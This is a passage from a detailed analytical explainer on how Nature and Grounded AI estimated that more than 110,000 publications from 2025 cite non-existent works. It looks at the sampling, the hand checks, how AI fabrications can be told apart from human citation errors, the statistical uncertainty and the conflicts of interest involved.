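Eggleton has written the fullest public account by a customer, but it gives no figures for how many submissions IOP has screened, how many references the software flagged or how many of those were fabricated. For the size of the wider problem, it cites the audit of PubMed Central papers that Topaz led. In April Eggleton had told Naddaf and Quill that she did not know how big the problem was.

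She says that after the software has finished, staff still have to establish whether the cited work exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the faults in a manuscript point to carelessness or deliberate manipulation. A misspelled name or a broken link can be an honest mistake. IOP rarely finds direct evidence of intent, such as a record of payment, and Eggleton says every author it questions claims to have been careless.

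Morley is more optimistic and calls the problem "entirely solvable with the right verification procedures". Morley means references that have wrong details or cite works that don't exist, and software can find a large share of those. Eggleton is also worried about citation mills, businesses that sell researchers a guaranteed 10, 25 or 50 citations to their work. Those references cite real papers with correct metadata, so checking whether the papers exist won't catch them. The relevance check might catch some, but it will also flag honest references to work in neighbouring fields.

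### Submissions and published papers

Shockman told *Nature* that when publishers run Veracity on submissions in pilot programmes, it flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations as it does in published work. Naddaf and Quill take this to mean that publishers catch a large proportion of these citations before publication.

Suppose that 100 submissions to a journal contain 100 flagged references and the journal publishes 30 of the papers. If the editors ignored the flagged references and left them unchanged, the 30 papers would contain about 30 of them. After a tenfold drop in the rate, they would contain about three. The other 27 would be missing either because the editors rejected the papers with the most flags or because somebody corrected the references.

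Peer review and copy-editing can both reduce the number of flagged references without anyone noticing a fabrication. Authors who paste in unchecked references probably write weaker papers, which reviewers may reject without checking the references. Copy-editors routinely correct names, years and DOIs, which removes many flags from references to real works. Manuscripts are also messier than published articles, so the software probably misreads more of their references and raises more false alarms.

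The two groups of papers may also differ in other ways. Publishers with a serious problem have the most reason to join a pilot. Grounded AI has not published the figures from its pilots or named the journals in this comparison. Submissions are also more recent than published papers, so if authors' use of chatbots is growing, a manuscript submitted in early 2026 is more likely to contain invented references than an article published in 2025, whatever the editors do.

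Still, some editors catch fabricated references. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She finds suspicious entries with iThenticate, a plagiarism detector, and checks them by hand. Frontiers, a large Swiss publisher, reports that its own software flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though not all of these problems turn out to be real. By comparison, *Nature* confirmed invalid references in 65 publications, about 1.6% of its sample.

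These figures come from different fields and methods, so the differences between them can't measure how well screening works. Johnston's figure is the most persuasive, because she checked the references herself and rejected the papers over them. But it covers one journal for one month, and she says she did not make such checks before 2025.

A better test would run Veracity on the same manuscripts at submission and again at publication, and record why each flagged reference disappeared. It would also have to follow the rejected papers, because their authors can send them to another journal, and if that journal doesn't check references, the fabrications will be published anyway.

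## How did Nature and Grounded AI arrive at their figure?

About 7 million publications came out in 2025, too many to check, so Grounded AI drew a random sample of just over 4,000, ran Veracity on them and ranked them by risk. *Nature*'s reporters then examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. Grounded AI sells a product to address invalid references and benefits if the problem looks large, so it helps that the reporters made the final decisions about which publications counted.

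### The sample

The publications came from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. According to Naddaf and Quill, Grounded AI took an equal number from each publisher for each month of 2025. That works out to about 67 publications per publisher per month, or about 800 per publisher for the year. The sample included journal articles, book chapters and conference papers, and it covered all the subjects the five companies publish in.

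Estimating how common invalid references are requires a random sample. Cabanac learned of the strange reference to his preprint from a Google Scholar citation alert, and Veracity picked out Morley's examples, so neither can provide a rate. The earlier counts that Naddaf and Quill cite covered computer-science conference papers, and researchers in that field use language models to write manuscripts more than most other researchers do. The new sample was meant to show whether journals and books had the problem too.

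Taking equal numbers of articles from each publisher makes the publishers easier to compare, but it can skew the overall rate. Elsevier publishes far more articles than Sage, yet each supplied a fifth of the sample. The sample's overall rate matches the rate across the five publishers' total output only if large and small publishers have similar rates.

Grounded AI drew the publications from Crossref and Europe PMC. It analysed the full text of the Europe PMC publications and the deposited reference lists of the Crossref ones. Europe PMC specialises in biomedicine, so medical articles probably make up a larger share of the sample than of the literature as a whole.

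A full text includes the reference list that readers see, while a deposited list is a separate copy that may differ from it. Weber-Boer of Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that large bibliometric databases may leave out references that can't be verified, so their records may not match the publisher's website. She was talking about such databases in general, not Crossref in particular. But if an invented reference had been left out of a deposited list, Veracity could not have flagged it.

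### From 4,000 publications to 100

Grounded AI gave each publication a risk score based on how many of its references had major issues and how likely it was that AI had caused those issues. The company judged that likelihood using the errors it had found in 20,000 papers written by AI models.

The ranking saved the reporters a lot of checking. If 1.6% of publications contain an invalid reference, a random 100 would include only one or two such publications. To find 65 without a ranking, the reporters would have had to go through the entire sample. Assuming 40 references per publication, a reasonable guess for journal articles, they would have had to check about 160,000 references.

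The cut-off at 100 was a practical limit. Veracity found some risk of hallucinated references in a few hundred more publications, which the reporters did not check. Naddaf and Quill write that more checking would probably have found more cases.

Some of those cases would probably have been publications with a single invented reference, because a score that rises with the number of major issues ranks publications with many faults higher. For example, an article that cites a dozen real works with broken DOIs could outrank one with a single fabrication among 60 good references. How often this happened depends on how heavily Grounded AI weighted the likelihood of AI use, and the company has not published the formula.

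### The check by hand

*Nature*'s reporters followed a fixed sequence for each suspect reference:

1. They tried the link or DOI.
2. If it did not lead to the cited work, they searched the web.
3. If the search failed, they looked in the archives of the journal named in the reference.

If the work turned up at any step, they accepted the reference. If the archives did not contain it either, they classed the reference as invalid.

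Naddaf and Quill print an example that shows why all three steps are useful, taken from a 2025 study that had AI generate references. It credits J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, 2022, volume 18, pages 351–378. The DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs but does not resolve.

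The web search is harder to interpret. Schleider has published research on single-session treatments for teenagers, the other two have written papers with Schleider, and some of their real titles share words with the invented one. A search will therefore probably return several similar papers that the checker has to rule out. The best way to check is to look in the journal's archive and see whether volume 18 contains the article.

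Many references have no DOI, so the check begins with the web search. Morley lists one such reference, from an Indonesian economics journal, among those whose source does not appear to exist. He prints it as Maignan and Ferrell, "Corporate social responsibility and sustainable reputation management", *Journal of Strategic Marketing*, 2022, volume 30, issue 2, pages 101–120. A checker who finds nothing on the web can open that issue and look for the article.

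The sequence lets most metadata errors through, as it should. The dentistry trial with a bad DOI would fail the first step but pass the second. The hospice study credited to the wrong journal would also pass, because a search for its title leads to the journal that published it. Even the beige-fat paper listed under another team's names would probably pass, since its title, journal and volume are correct.

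In the first step, a checker has to read the page the DOI opens, because a working DOI can lead to a different article, as it does in the thyroid reference.

Other references are hard to classify even with all three steps. The one that puzzled Cabanac appeared in the *International Dental Journal* in 2026, too late for the sample, but the sample may well contain others like it. A checker who searched the web could find his 2021 preprint and accept the reference as a garbled version of it, or could decide that the work as described does not exist. The journal corrected the reference in March to cite the preprint. Naddaf and Quill give no rule for how close a match had to be, so the reporters presumably used their judgement.

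The last step works best for articles in journals with complete online archives. A book, thesis or report has no journal archive to search, and some small journals do not put their back issues online. The published diagram of the sequence has a separate outcome for such cases, "Unable to check".

### What the reporters found

Of the 100 publications, 65 contained at least one invalid reference. In another 22, the references Veracity had flagged led to genuine works. For the other 13, the reporters could not tell whether every cited work existed.

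Some of these 13 publications cited articles supposedly published in regional, non-English journals. Such articles may be real but hard to find. Other publications had references with mismatched metadata that looked like plausible human errors, so those references may have been to real works.

The reporters left all 13 out of the count. This was cautious, since they were counting works that did not seem to exist and had not established that for these. But it made the count more likely to miss a chatbot-invented reference to an obscure regional journal than one to the *BMJ*.

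The figure is an estimate of how many publications contain at least one invalid reference. The number of invalid references in those publications must be at least as high and is probably higher, but Naddaf and Quill do not estimate it.

Each of the five publishers had more than five publications with references that the reporters could not validate, with no clear trend between publishers. Naddaf and Quill do not give the number for each publisher, but if the 65 confirmed cases were evenly divided, each would have 13. About 800 publications per publisher are too few to reveal anything except a large difference. Even if all five had the same underlying rate, chance could easily give one of them 9 cases and another 17. The result is good evidence that all five have let invalid references through, but it doesn't show that they are equally good at keeping them out.

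Morley's examples also fit this pattern. The faulty references in his article for *Research Information* include at least one from each of the five publishers, although those from Wiley and Sage are metadata errors in references to real works. He does not say whether any of them came from the sample.

All five publishers told *Nature* that they check references during screening and editing, and that they planned to investigate the publications the analysis had flagged. Taylor & Francis added that its ethics team was already investigating some of them. *Nature* quotes none of the five disputing the results. *Nature* belongs to Springer Nature, one of the publishers in the sample, but its news team is editorially independent.

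### From 65 publications to more than 110,000

Finally, dividing 65 by 4,000 gives 1.625%, and 1.625% of 7 million is about 114,000. The sample was slightly larger than 4,000, so the exact result is slightly lower. Naddaf and Quill call their figure a "rough estimate" and put the number of affected publications at "more than 110,000 of the 7 million or so".

The calculation counts the 13 undecided publications, and the roughly 3,900 that nobody checked by hand, as having no invalid references. It also applies the rate at five large publishers to all other publishers. Naddaf and Quill state this second assumption when they make the estimate conditional on the rate holding across the academic literature.

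The estimate depends as much on the total of 7 million publications as on the 1.6% rate. Every million publications more or fewer changes the estimate by about 16,000. The feature gives no source for the 7 million. The total must include much more than research articles in journals, which is reasonable because the sample did too.

The phrase "more than 110,000" also gives a clue to the exact size of the sample, which *Nature* did not print. If the 60 groups were exactly equal, the total has to be a multiple of 60:

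| Publications per group | Sample | Share with an invalid reference | Estimate for 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 4,020 | 1.62% | 113,200 |
| 68 | 4,080 | 1.59% | 111,500 |
| 69 | 4,140 | 1.57% | 109,900 |

With 69 publications per group, the estimate would be just under 110,000. The sample was therefore probably 4,020 or 4,080, unless the "7 million or so" was slightly more than 7 million. A sample of about 4,100 would give an estimate of 111,000, but that figure does not appear in the feature and is more precise than 65 cases can support.

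The estimate dates from April 2026. Retraction Watch wrote on 7 May that *Nature* had reported it "last month". *The Lancet* published the PubMed Central audit led by Topaz that same day, according to The Slop's *97 million citations scanned fake references surged 12 fold*. Anyone who dates *Nature*'s estimate to May has probably confused it with that audit.

Morley claimed that hundreds of thousands of papers were affected. For the total to reach 200,000 out of 7 million, about 114 publications in a sample of 4,000 would have to be affected, 49 more than the 65 the reporters confirmed. Veracity had found some risk in a few hundred others, and Morley may have counted some of those. But nobody had checked them by hand, so *Nature*'s lower number has better support.

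Naddaf and Quill also estimate in the feature that "at least tens of thousands" of 2025 publications probably contain invalid references generated by AI. The 110,000 figure covers invalid references from any cause. The reporters' check could establish that a work did not seem to exist, but not who or what had made it up. For "tens of thousands" to be right, AI would have to be responsible in at least 20,000 of the 110,000 publications, or about 18%.

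## How can an AI fabrication be told from a human error?

A reference doesn't record whether a person or an AI wrote it. Unless the author explains how an error happened, investigators have to infer its source from the type of error, or from how much more common that type has become since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both methods require knowing what errors people made without AI.

### Errors before ChatGPT

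People often made errors in references. Wager and Middleton (2021), in *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals*, reviewed studies of reference accuracy and found that a median of 38% of references had a metadata error. *Citation accuracy*, a summary of this research, reports that the studies ranged from 4% to 67%.

Many of these errors were small. In *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, Mohta (2008) checked 106 references from one issue of an Indian journal of paediatric surgery and found errors in 29. The most common error was a wrong co-author name, which occurred 22 times. Only two references had the wrong journal.

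Authors also misreport what their sources say, which researchers call a quotation error. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not changed since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gave a higher total, 25.4%, because it counted errors differently. With the new method, the older studies give 17.0%.

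Such errors occur partly because many authors don't read what they cite. Tay mentions a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of citers read the original. The rest probably copy references from other papers, including any mistakes.

Some pre-AI references cited works that did not exist. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned decades before ChatGPT that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary". The best-documented case is "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two others, which Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a reference. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) found 398 citations of it in the Web of Science. Most were in conference papers, whose authors had apparently left the example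 in the template they were filling in. Other papers cited it to support claims about semiconductors or blood pressure.

That case was easy to explain because hundreds of papers cited the same non-existent work. Topaz's test of 26 language models showed that they mostly invent a different reference each time, so a non-existent work that only one recent paper cites is more likely to come from a model.

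Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers, are another possible source of invalid references. A mill that invents its data has little reason to be careful with its references, and its writers can invent those with or without a chatbot. Naddaf and Quill write that nobody knows how much fabricated papers contribute to the problem. Such papers existed before ChatGPT. In 2021, the preprint by Cabanac and two colleagues that the dental journal miscited in 2026 described suspicious articles that cited non-existent literature, although Cabanac's team suspected that text-generating software was already involved.

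### Grounded AI's 20,000 synthetic papers

To learn what AI errors look like, Grounded AI had two AI models generate 20,000 papers and identified the most common errors in the papers' references. It then used the results to judge how likely AI was to have caused the major issues Veracity found in real publications. Morley says the company generated the papers through the ChatGPT API, a service that lets software send requests to OpenAI's models, so both models were probably OpenAI's.

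Synthetic papers are useful because their origin is certain. If one cites a work that does not exist, the cause cannot be human error. Grounded AI has not published its catalogue of errors, but other studies suggest what it might contain.

Every fabricated reference in Walters and Wilder's 2023 experiment combined a real journal name with a non-existent article title, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Rao and Callison-Burch report that Ansari examined 100 hallucinated references from papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and found that each had several wrong fields and 66 were completely invented.

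*Testing Our Foundations*, the study of computing-education papers, confirmed 30 fabricated references, of which 17 had a real title but an author list that was at least partly made up. One of them cites a real 2023 paper on AI code generation with the correct conference and DOI, but credits it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, three prominent researchers in the field who did not write it. People often misspell a co-author's name, but they rarely replace all the authors with other plausible ones.

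Models also make ordinary mistakes. In the Walters and Wilder experiment, 43% of GPT-3.5's citations to real works had a substantive error, such as a wrong volume or page number, compared with 24% of GPT-4's. The human median of 38% falls between the two. The studies define errors differently, but a wrong page number is poor evidence of AI use.

Synthetic papers also differ from published papers. A model wrote each synthetic paper in full, while a researcher may use a chatbot for three references out of 50 and then correct two of them. Researchers also use many models besides the two that Grounded AI tested, and error rates vary greatly between models. The biggest gap is that synthetic papers show only how often AI makes a given error. To infer the error's cause, Grounded AI also needs to know how often people make it.

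### How much an error reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why both rates matter. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 papers contain references produced with AI, and a reference with a real title and completely wrong authors appears in 10% of these AI-assisted papers and 0.5% of the others. That gives 20 AI-assisted papers with the error and 4 others, so a paper with the error has an 83% chance of being AI-assisted. A bad DOI is weaker evidence of AI use. If it appears in 30% of AI-assisted papers and 15% of the others, 60 AI-assisted papers and 120 others have one, so a paper with a bad DOI has a 33% chance of being AI-assisted.

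The first error is 20 times as common in AI-assisted papers, and the second is twice as common. How high this ratio has to be depends on the share of papers that are AI-assisted to begin with:

| Share of papers that are AI-assisted | Ratio above which AI is the likelier explanation | Chance of AI assistance, given wrong authors | Chance of AI assistance, given a bad DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 51% | 10% |
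| 20% | 4 | 83% | 33% |
| 50% | 1 | 95% | 67% |

The same error can therefore be stronger evidence of AI fabrication in a field where more authors use chatbots. The share who do is hard to determine. Liang (2025) put modification by language models at up to 9% for mathematics papers and the *Nature* family of journals, while Holzwarth's estimate for biomedical papers in late 2025 was 89%. Both figures concern the text of papers, not the references, so the share of authors who use chatbots for references is probably well below 89%.

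AI may not have caused the error in an AI-assisted paper, because people who use chatbots still make their own mistakes. In the example, half of the AI-assisted papers with a bad DOI would have had one even without AI.

Several errors together are stronger evidence of AI fabrication than one. If two errors are independent and each is five times as common in AI-assisted papers, the combination is 25 times as common. But errors in the same reference list often have a common cause. *Types of Errors Hiding in Google Scholar Data* examined about 270 references exported from Google Scholar and found author errors in 19.4% and title errors in 20.8%. Some titles combined parts of two chapters from the same book. An author who imported a whole list from Google Scholar could end up with many strange references without using a language model.

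### Comparing 2025 with earlier years

Morley told *Nature* that the types of citation problem in 2025 differ from those his team saw before language models became widespread. This is relevant evidence because his team has examined many faulty references, but the feature gives no figures for the earlier errors and reports no matched sample from before 2023.

Grounded AI could collect such a sample fairly easily by drawing 4,000 publications from the same five publishers in 2021, ranking them with the same software, and having reporters check the top 100 by the same rules. If the reporters confirmed invalid references in only five publications, something new would explain most of the 65 found in 2025, but if they confirmed 50, AI would be a minor factor.

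Without that comparison, the method is partly circular. The risk score is higher for publications whose errors look like AI errors, so the top 100 would contain many such errors even if people had made them all. Checking by hand solves this problem only for whether the cited works exist, not for whether AI made the errors. In 22 of the 100 publications, the flagged references were genuine, so a high score is weak evidence about any single paper.

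*Testing Our Foundations* does cover earlier years, applying the same rules to papers published in the same computing-education venues from 2021 to 2026. Of the 464 suspicious references checked by hand, 30 were confirmed as fabricated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. This is good evidence that fabrications of this kind are new in that field, although it rests on only 14 papers.

A paired design can also provide a human baseline. *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* compares the real reference lists of 10,000 papers with lists that GPT-4o generated for the same papers, to study which works people and models choose to cite. Grounded AI could use a similar design to compare human and AI errors.

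### Two other solutions

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid judging the cause of each error. They measured the share of references that their software could not match to a real work. The share was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treat that level as the normal rate of human errors and failed searches, and attribute only the excess since then to language models.

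If, for example, 0.2% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.5% are now, the excess is 0.3 percentage points. An unmatched reference today would then have a 60% chance of being a hallucination, but the method can't identify which ones are. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this calculation in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of four collections of papers. In all four, the share of references that did not exist agreed with the calculated share within the margin of error.

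The students judged only whether the works existed. The case for AI as the cause depends on the timing and on the finding that research areas with more AI-written text also had more excess unmatched references. The excess would also include unmatched references caused by anything else that changed after 2022, such as an increase in paper-mill output. Still, subtracting a baseline estimates AI's overall contribution better than judging references by their appearance, because it accounts for how often people and software made errors before.

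According to Retraction Watch, Topaz's team, which audited PubMed Central papers, used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as informally shortened titles. This leaves references whose titles match no known work, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot, a paper mill or a confused author invented them.

The audit starts in January 2023, so it has no data from before ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that the rate held steady throughout 2023 at about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Many of those papers were probably written before chatbots were in common use, so 2023 can still serve as a rough baseline. By the end of 2025 the rate was 51.3 per 10,000. If people produced all the fabricated references in 2023 and continued at the same rate, human fabrications would account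 for about 8% of the later figure.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) took a third approach to papers at computer-science conferences. It counted only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong, and ignored differences in year or venue and small variations in names. These choices are sensible because people often get a year wrong but rarely invent a work. The paper found increases in these errors at several conferences after ChatGPT's release.

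### When human and machine errors overlap

Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told *Nature* that human and machine errors "can often overlap". Sometimes they look the same, as with a bad DOI.

In other cases, a person and a machine both contribute to the error. Tay found that academic search tools almost never invent works, but sometimes repeat small metadata errors from the index they search. A typist may have made those errors years earlier. Publishers' systems also introduce errors. Of 828 suspicious references that the computing-education team examined in detail, 229 were correct in the published PDF but wrong in the publisher's data. In one case, the publisher's data listed the surname Chesñevar as "Ches nevar".

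Authors can sometimes confirm that a false reference came from an AI. Brett Duane, a co-author of the dental paper that miscited Cabanac, told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" and that it was added inadvertently during drafting. Several academics who had cited non-existent sources told the Dutch weekly *De Groene* that they had done so unintentionally after asking a chatbot a question, according to Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly*. These admissions are more direct evidence than any pattern of errors, but authors who invented references deliberately would also have good reason to blame a chatbot.

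### What the 65 cases support

The reporters' failed searches are good evidence that each of the 65 publications cites at least one work that doesn't exist. The claim that AI invented these works is an inference, and the feature rightly says only that they "might have been hallucinated". In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues similarly warn that incomplete information, unusual publications or simple mistakes could also explain the references they could not verify in 69 papers.

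For the 65 as a group, though, AI is probably the main cause. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, Topaz's audit found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023 and one in 458 from 2025. The 2023 rate is about 16% of the 2025 rate. If the same proportion applied to *Nature*'s sample, about 11 of the 65 cases would have occurred without the rise, and about 54 would be due to it.

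This estimate is only a rough guide because the two teams used different methods and samples. But it is far above the 18% needed for *Nature*'s "tens of thousands" to be correct. That statement would be wrong only if the share with other causes were about five times as large as Topaz's figures suggest.

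## How reliable is the figure?

The estimated rate of 1.6% is almost certainly too low for the five publishers in the sample, because *Nature*'s reporters checked only the 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications. It could be too high or too low for all other publishers, because the sample didn't include them. Both problems affect the total of more than 110,000.

Every publication that the reporters wrongly counted or missed changes the estimate by 1,750 (seven million divided by 4,000).

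### Chance

Another random sample of the same size would probably have contained a few more or fewer than 65 affected publications. The standard error, which measures how much a share varies from sample to sample, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share (0.01625) and n is the sample size (4,000). This gives 0.2 percentage points. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 2.1%, or about 89,000 to 145,000 of 7 million publications. The usual method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, gives 1.2% to 2.0% but is slightly inaccurate for small shares.

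If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided that the count in each sample was correct and the sample represented the whole literature. Neither condition holds here, so the uncertainty is at least as large as the interval indicates.

Grounded AI would have learned more by having people check more of its 4,000 publications than by sampling 16,000, although the larger sample would have roughly halved the interval.

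### The publications nobody checked

Veracity found some risk of hallucinated references in a few hundred publications below the top 100. Suppose there were 300. The estimate then depends heavily on how many of them really contain an invalid reference:

| Share of the 300 with an invalid reference | Affected publications in the sample | Estimate for 7 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 114,000 |
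| One in ten | 95 | 166,000 |
| One in six | 115 | 201,000 |
| Half | 215 | 376,000 |

The top row is very unlikely, because it would be right only if every affected publication were in the top 100. The ranking was not that accurate, since 22 of those 100 were publications whose flagged references were genuine. The bottom row is probably too high. The reporters confirmed 65% of the top 100, and if the ranking works at all, the share should be lower further down the list. A share of one in ten seems cautious.

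Morley's claim that "hundreds of thousands of papers" were affected requires a rate of about one in six. That is well within the plausible range, so he may be right, but his number is still a guess without a published calculation.

A breakdown of the 65 cases by rank would narrow the range a lot. For example, 40 of them might be in the first 50 places and 25 in the next 50. If the number kept falling by the same proportion with every further 50 publications, the top 400 would contain about 104 affected publications, and the estimate would be 182,000. If the split was 35 and 30, the number would fall much more slowly, the top 400 would contain about 174, and the estimate would be 304,000.

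Veracity presumably found little or no risk in the remaining 3,600 or so publications. If even 1% of them cite a work that doesn't exist, that would add 36 publications to the count in the sample and 63,000 to the estimate.

The number of invalid references that Veracity overlooks is unknown, but other checkers overlook some. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of the 33 problematic references, the best tool missed one and the worst missed 15. These numbers can't be applied to Veracity, because the study didn't test it and the 33 included wrong DOIs and mismatched authors as well as works that could not be found. Still, the results make it hard to believe that the 3,600 are all clean.

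A modest extra check of 300 of these publications, picked at random, would have helped. If none had contained an invalid reference, the reporters could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all these publications did. (By the statisticians' "rule of three", the upper limit after n checks without a single case is about 3/n.) The check would have been tedious, because 300 publications with 40 references each contain about 12,000 references, and the reporters could not have relied on Veracity to point out the suspect ones.

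Finally, if all 13 of the publications that the reporters could not settle had an invalid reference, the estimate would be 136,500.

### Five publishers and everybody else

The analysis took equal samples from publishers of unequal size, which could skew the estimate. Outsiders can't correct for this because *Nature* did not publish the number of cases for each publisher.

Suppose the five publishers account for 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of their combined output and have 21, 14, 12, 10 and 8 of the 65 cases, in that order. Weighting each publisher's rate by its size then raises the overall rate to almost 2.0% and the estimate to about 138,000. If the case counts are reversed, so that the smallest publisher has 21, the rate is 1.3% and the estimate is about 91,000. These shifts are about as large as the error from chance. The real effect of weighting is probably smaller, since Naddaf and Quill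 saw no clear trend between publishers.

A riskier step was to apply the rate at these five publishers to all the others. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the five published 2.5 million of the 7 million works. At 1.6%, about 41,000 of those are affected. The total would be about 77,000 if the other 4.5 million works have half that rate, and about 187,000 if they have double.

The rate of invalid references could plausibly be higher or lower outside the largest publishers. Small publishers have less money for checking software and fewer staff to follow up its warnings, so they may let more invalid references through. But the rest of the literature also includes much work in languages and fields where authors may rarely ask a chatbot for sources. Some smaller publishers also take the problem more seriously than the largest ones do. IOP Publishing, for example, now screens every submission to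 the journals it owns.

If this guess about their size is right, the five publishers alone would account for tens of thousands of affected publications, whatever the rate at other publishers.

The sample also probably contains too much medicine, because part of it came from Europe PMC. Medicine may have fewer invented references than some other fields. Zhao and colleagues, whose results Badalova and Mayr summarise, estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers in 2025 were hallucinated, compared with 1.91% on SSRN, a site for preprints, mostly in the social sciences. Some of that gap must arise because most SSRN papers have not been through a journal's editing. Still, a sample with too much medicine would probably give too low a rate for the whole literature.

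### Missing reference lists

Kathryn Weber-Boer has said that large databases may leave out references they can't verify, which supports the case that the true number is higher. The deposited reference lists that Grounded AI took from Crossref could have this gap, though nobody has shown that they do.

Some reference lists are missing altogether from OpenCitations, a free index of citations between works that gets much of its data from Crossref. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026), a study of journals that inflate one another's citation counts, compares its results with official figures separately for journals with and without reference lists in the index.

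Publications without a reference list affect *Nature*'s estimate differently depending on whether Grounded AI kept them in its sample. If it did, they counted as having no invalid references, which made the rate too low. If it left them out, the rate describes only publications with a list, and applying it to all 7 million publications makes the total too high, because editorials, book reviews and letters often cite little or nothing.

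Publishers' systems can introduce errors into deposited reference lists, as in the computing-education study. Such an error can't easily make *Nature* count a real work as an invalid reference, because the reporters would usually find the work with a web search. But it can raise the risk score of a publication with no invalid references, which can push a publication that does have them out of the top 100 and lower the final number.

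Grounded AI could test for some of these problems by comparing the publications it read in full text with those it read as deposited reference lists. If confirmed cases were much more common in the full-text group, one likely reason would be that references are missing from the deposited lists. Another would be differences between medicine and other fields, so the fairest comparison would use only medical papers from both groups.

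### What the 7 million includes

A count of "scholarly publications" can include many things besides articles, and databases differ in what they include. In the citation-stacking study's data for 2020, 221,918 records were downloads from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a public database of where people have recorded plants and animals. Each download has a DOI and a list of the datasets and publications its records came from. It therefore counts as a citing work, even though nobody wrote a reference list for it, with or without AI.

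These downloads have DOIs from DataCite, a registry used mainly for research data, and there's no reason to think *Nature*'s total includes them. Counting the same work twice, as a preprint and as a journal article, would be a different issue, because an author can copy an invented reference from one version to the other. The two versions could be defined as one affected publication or two, but they count as one for a reader who wants to know how many studies have the problem.

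### Could the 65 include real works?

A failed search is weaker evidence of fabrication for some types of work than for others. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated screening may not fully cover books, websites, clinical guidelines and sources that databases do not index. It recommends following a failed automated search with a manual check, not treating it as proof of fabrication. *Nature*'s reporters did check manually, which is the main reason to trust the 65.

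Without it, the estimate would be unreliable. The five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of 71 genuine references. Even a checker that wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine references, far fewer than any of those tools, would have a 33% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a paper with 40 genuine references (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). At that rate, more than 2 million of the 7 million publications would appear to have a problem.

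The reporters could also have classed a real work as non-existent in their manual check, for example if the reference gave a translated title and the wrong journal.

Such mistakes can't lower the estimate much, though. Even if the reporters were wrong about ten of the 65 publications, the estimate would still be 96,000. Correcting a wrong decision about one reference might not remove the publication from the count, because the ranking favoured publications with many faults and another of its references may be invalid. At most 65 publications could be removed from the count, while thousands that weren't checked could add to it.

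### Who benefits from the number?

Grounded AI sells Veracity, a tool for checking references, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate. In *Research Information*, Morley tells publishers that journals already face punishment for too much self-citation and will one day face it for fake or inaccurate references. Failing to prepare, he writes, "may be a severe risk to longevity". He then recommends automatic checks and names Veracity. The five publishers are also potential customers.

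This interest could not easily have changed the result through the ranking. If Veracity had flagged harmless references to make the problem look worse, the publications containing them would have taken up places in the top 100, and the reporters would have rejected those references. That would have lowered the count, so a company that wanted a high count had good reason to make the ranking accurate.

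The sample is harder to verify. Grounded AI selected it and, if it wanted a high figure, could have favoured weak journals within each publisher. There is no sign that it did, but outsiders can't rule it out without the list of publications.

The reporters do not seem to have simply accepted the company's word. They left out 35 of the 100 publications it found most suspicious and published a much smaller number than the one Morley announced the next day.

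*Nature* has the opposite conflict of interest, because its owner, Springer Nature, is one of the five publishers and would presumably prefer a low figure. The news team is editorially independent, and it did report problems at all five. Leaving out the number for each publisher is defensible with such small samples, but it also spares Springer Nature an awkward comparison. It would have been better to print the five numbers with a warning that the differences could be due to chance, so that readers could do the weighting described above.

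A news team also has an incentive to favor a large number, which attracts more readers. The reporters resisted this fairly well by calling the figure rough and stating its main assumption.

### What outsiders can check

Neither *Nature* nor Grounded AI appears to have released the list of about 4,000 publications, the risk scores, the reporters' decisions or Veracity's code, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic but not the analysis. Badalova and Mayr put their hand-checked references in a public archive, where anyone who disagrees with a decision can look it up. Their test was far smaller, though, and didn't name a large number of papers by living authors. Releasing all the decisions might have wrongly exposed some people, but *Nature* could have published the sample without saying which publications had failed.

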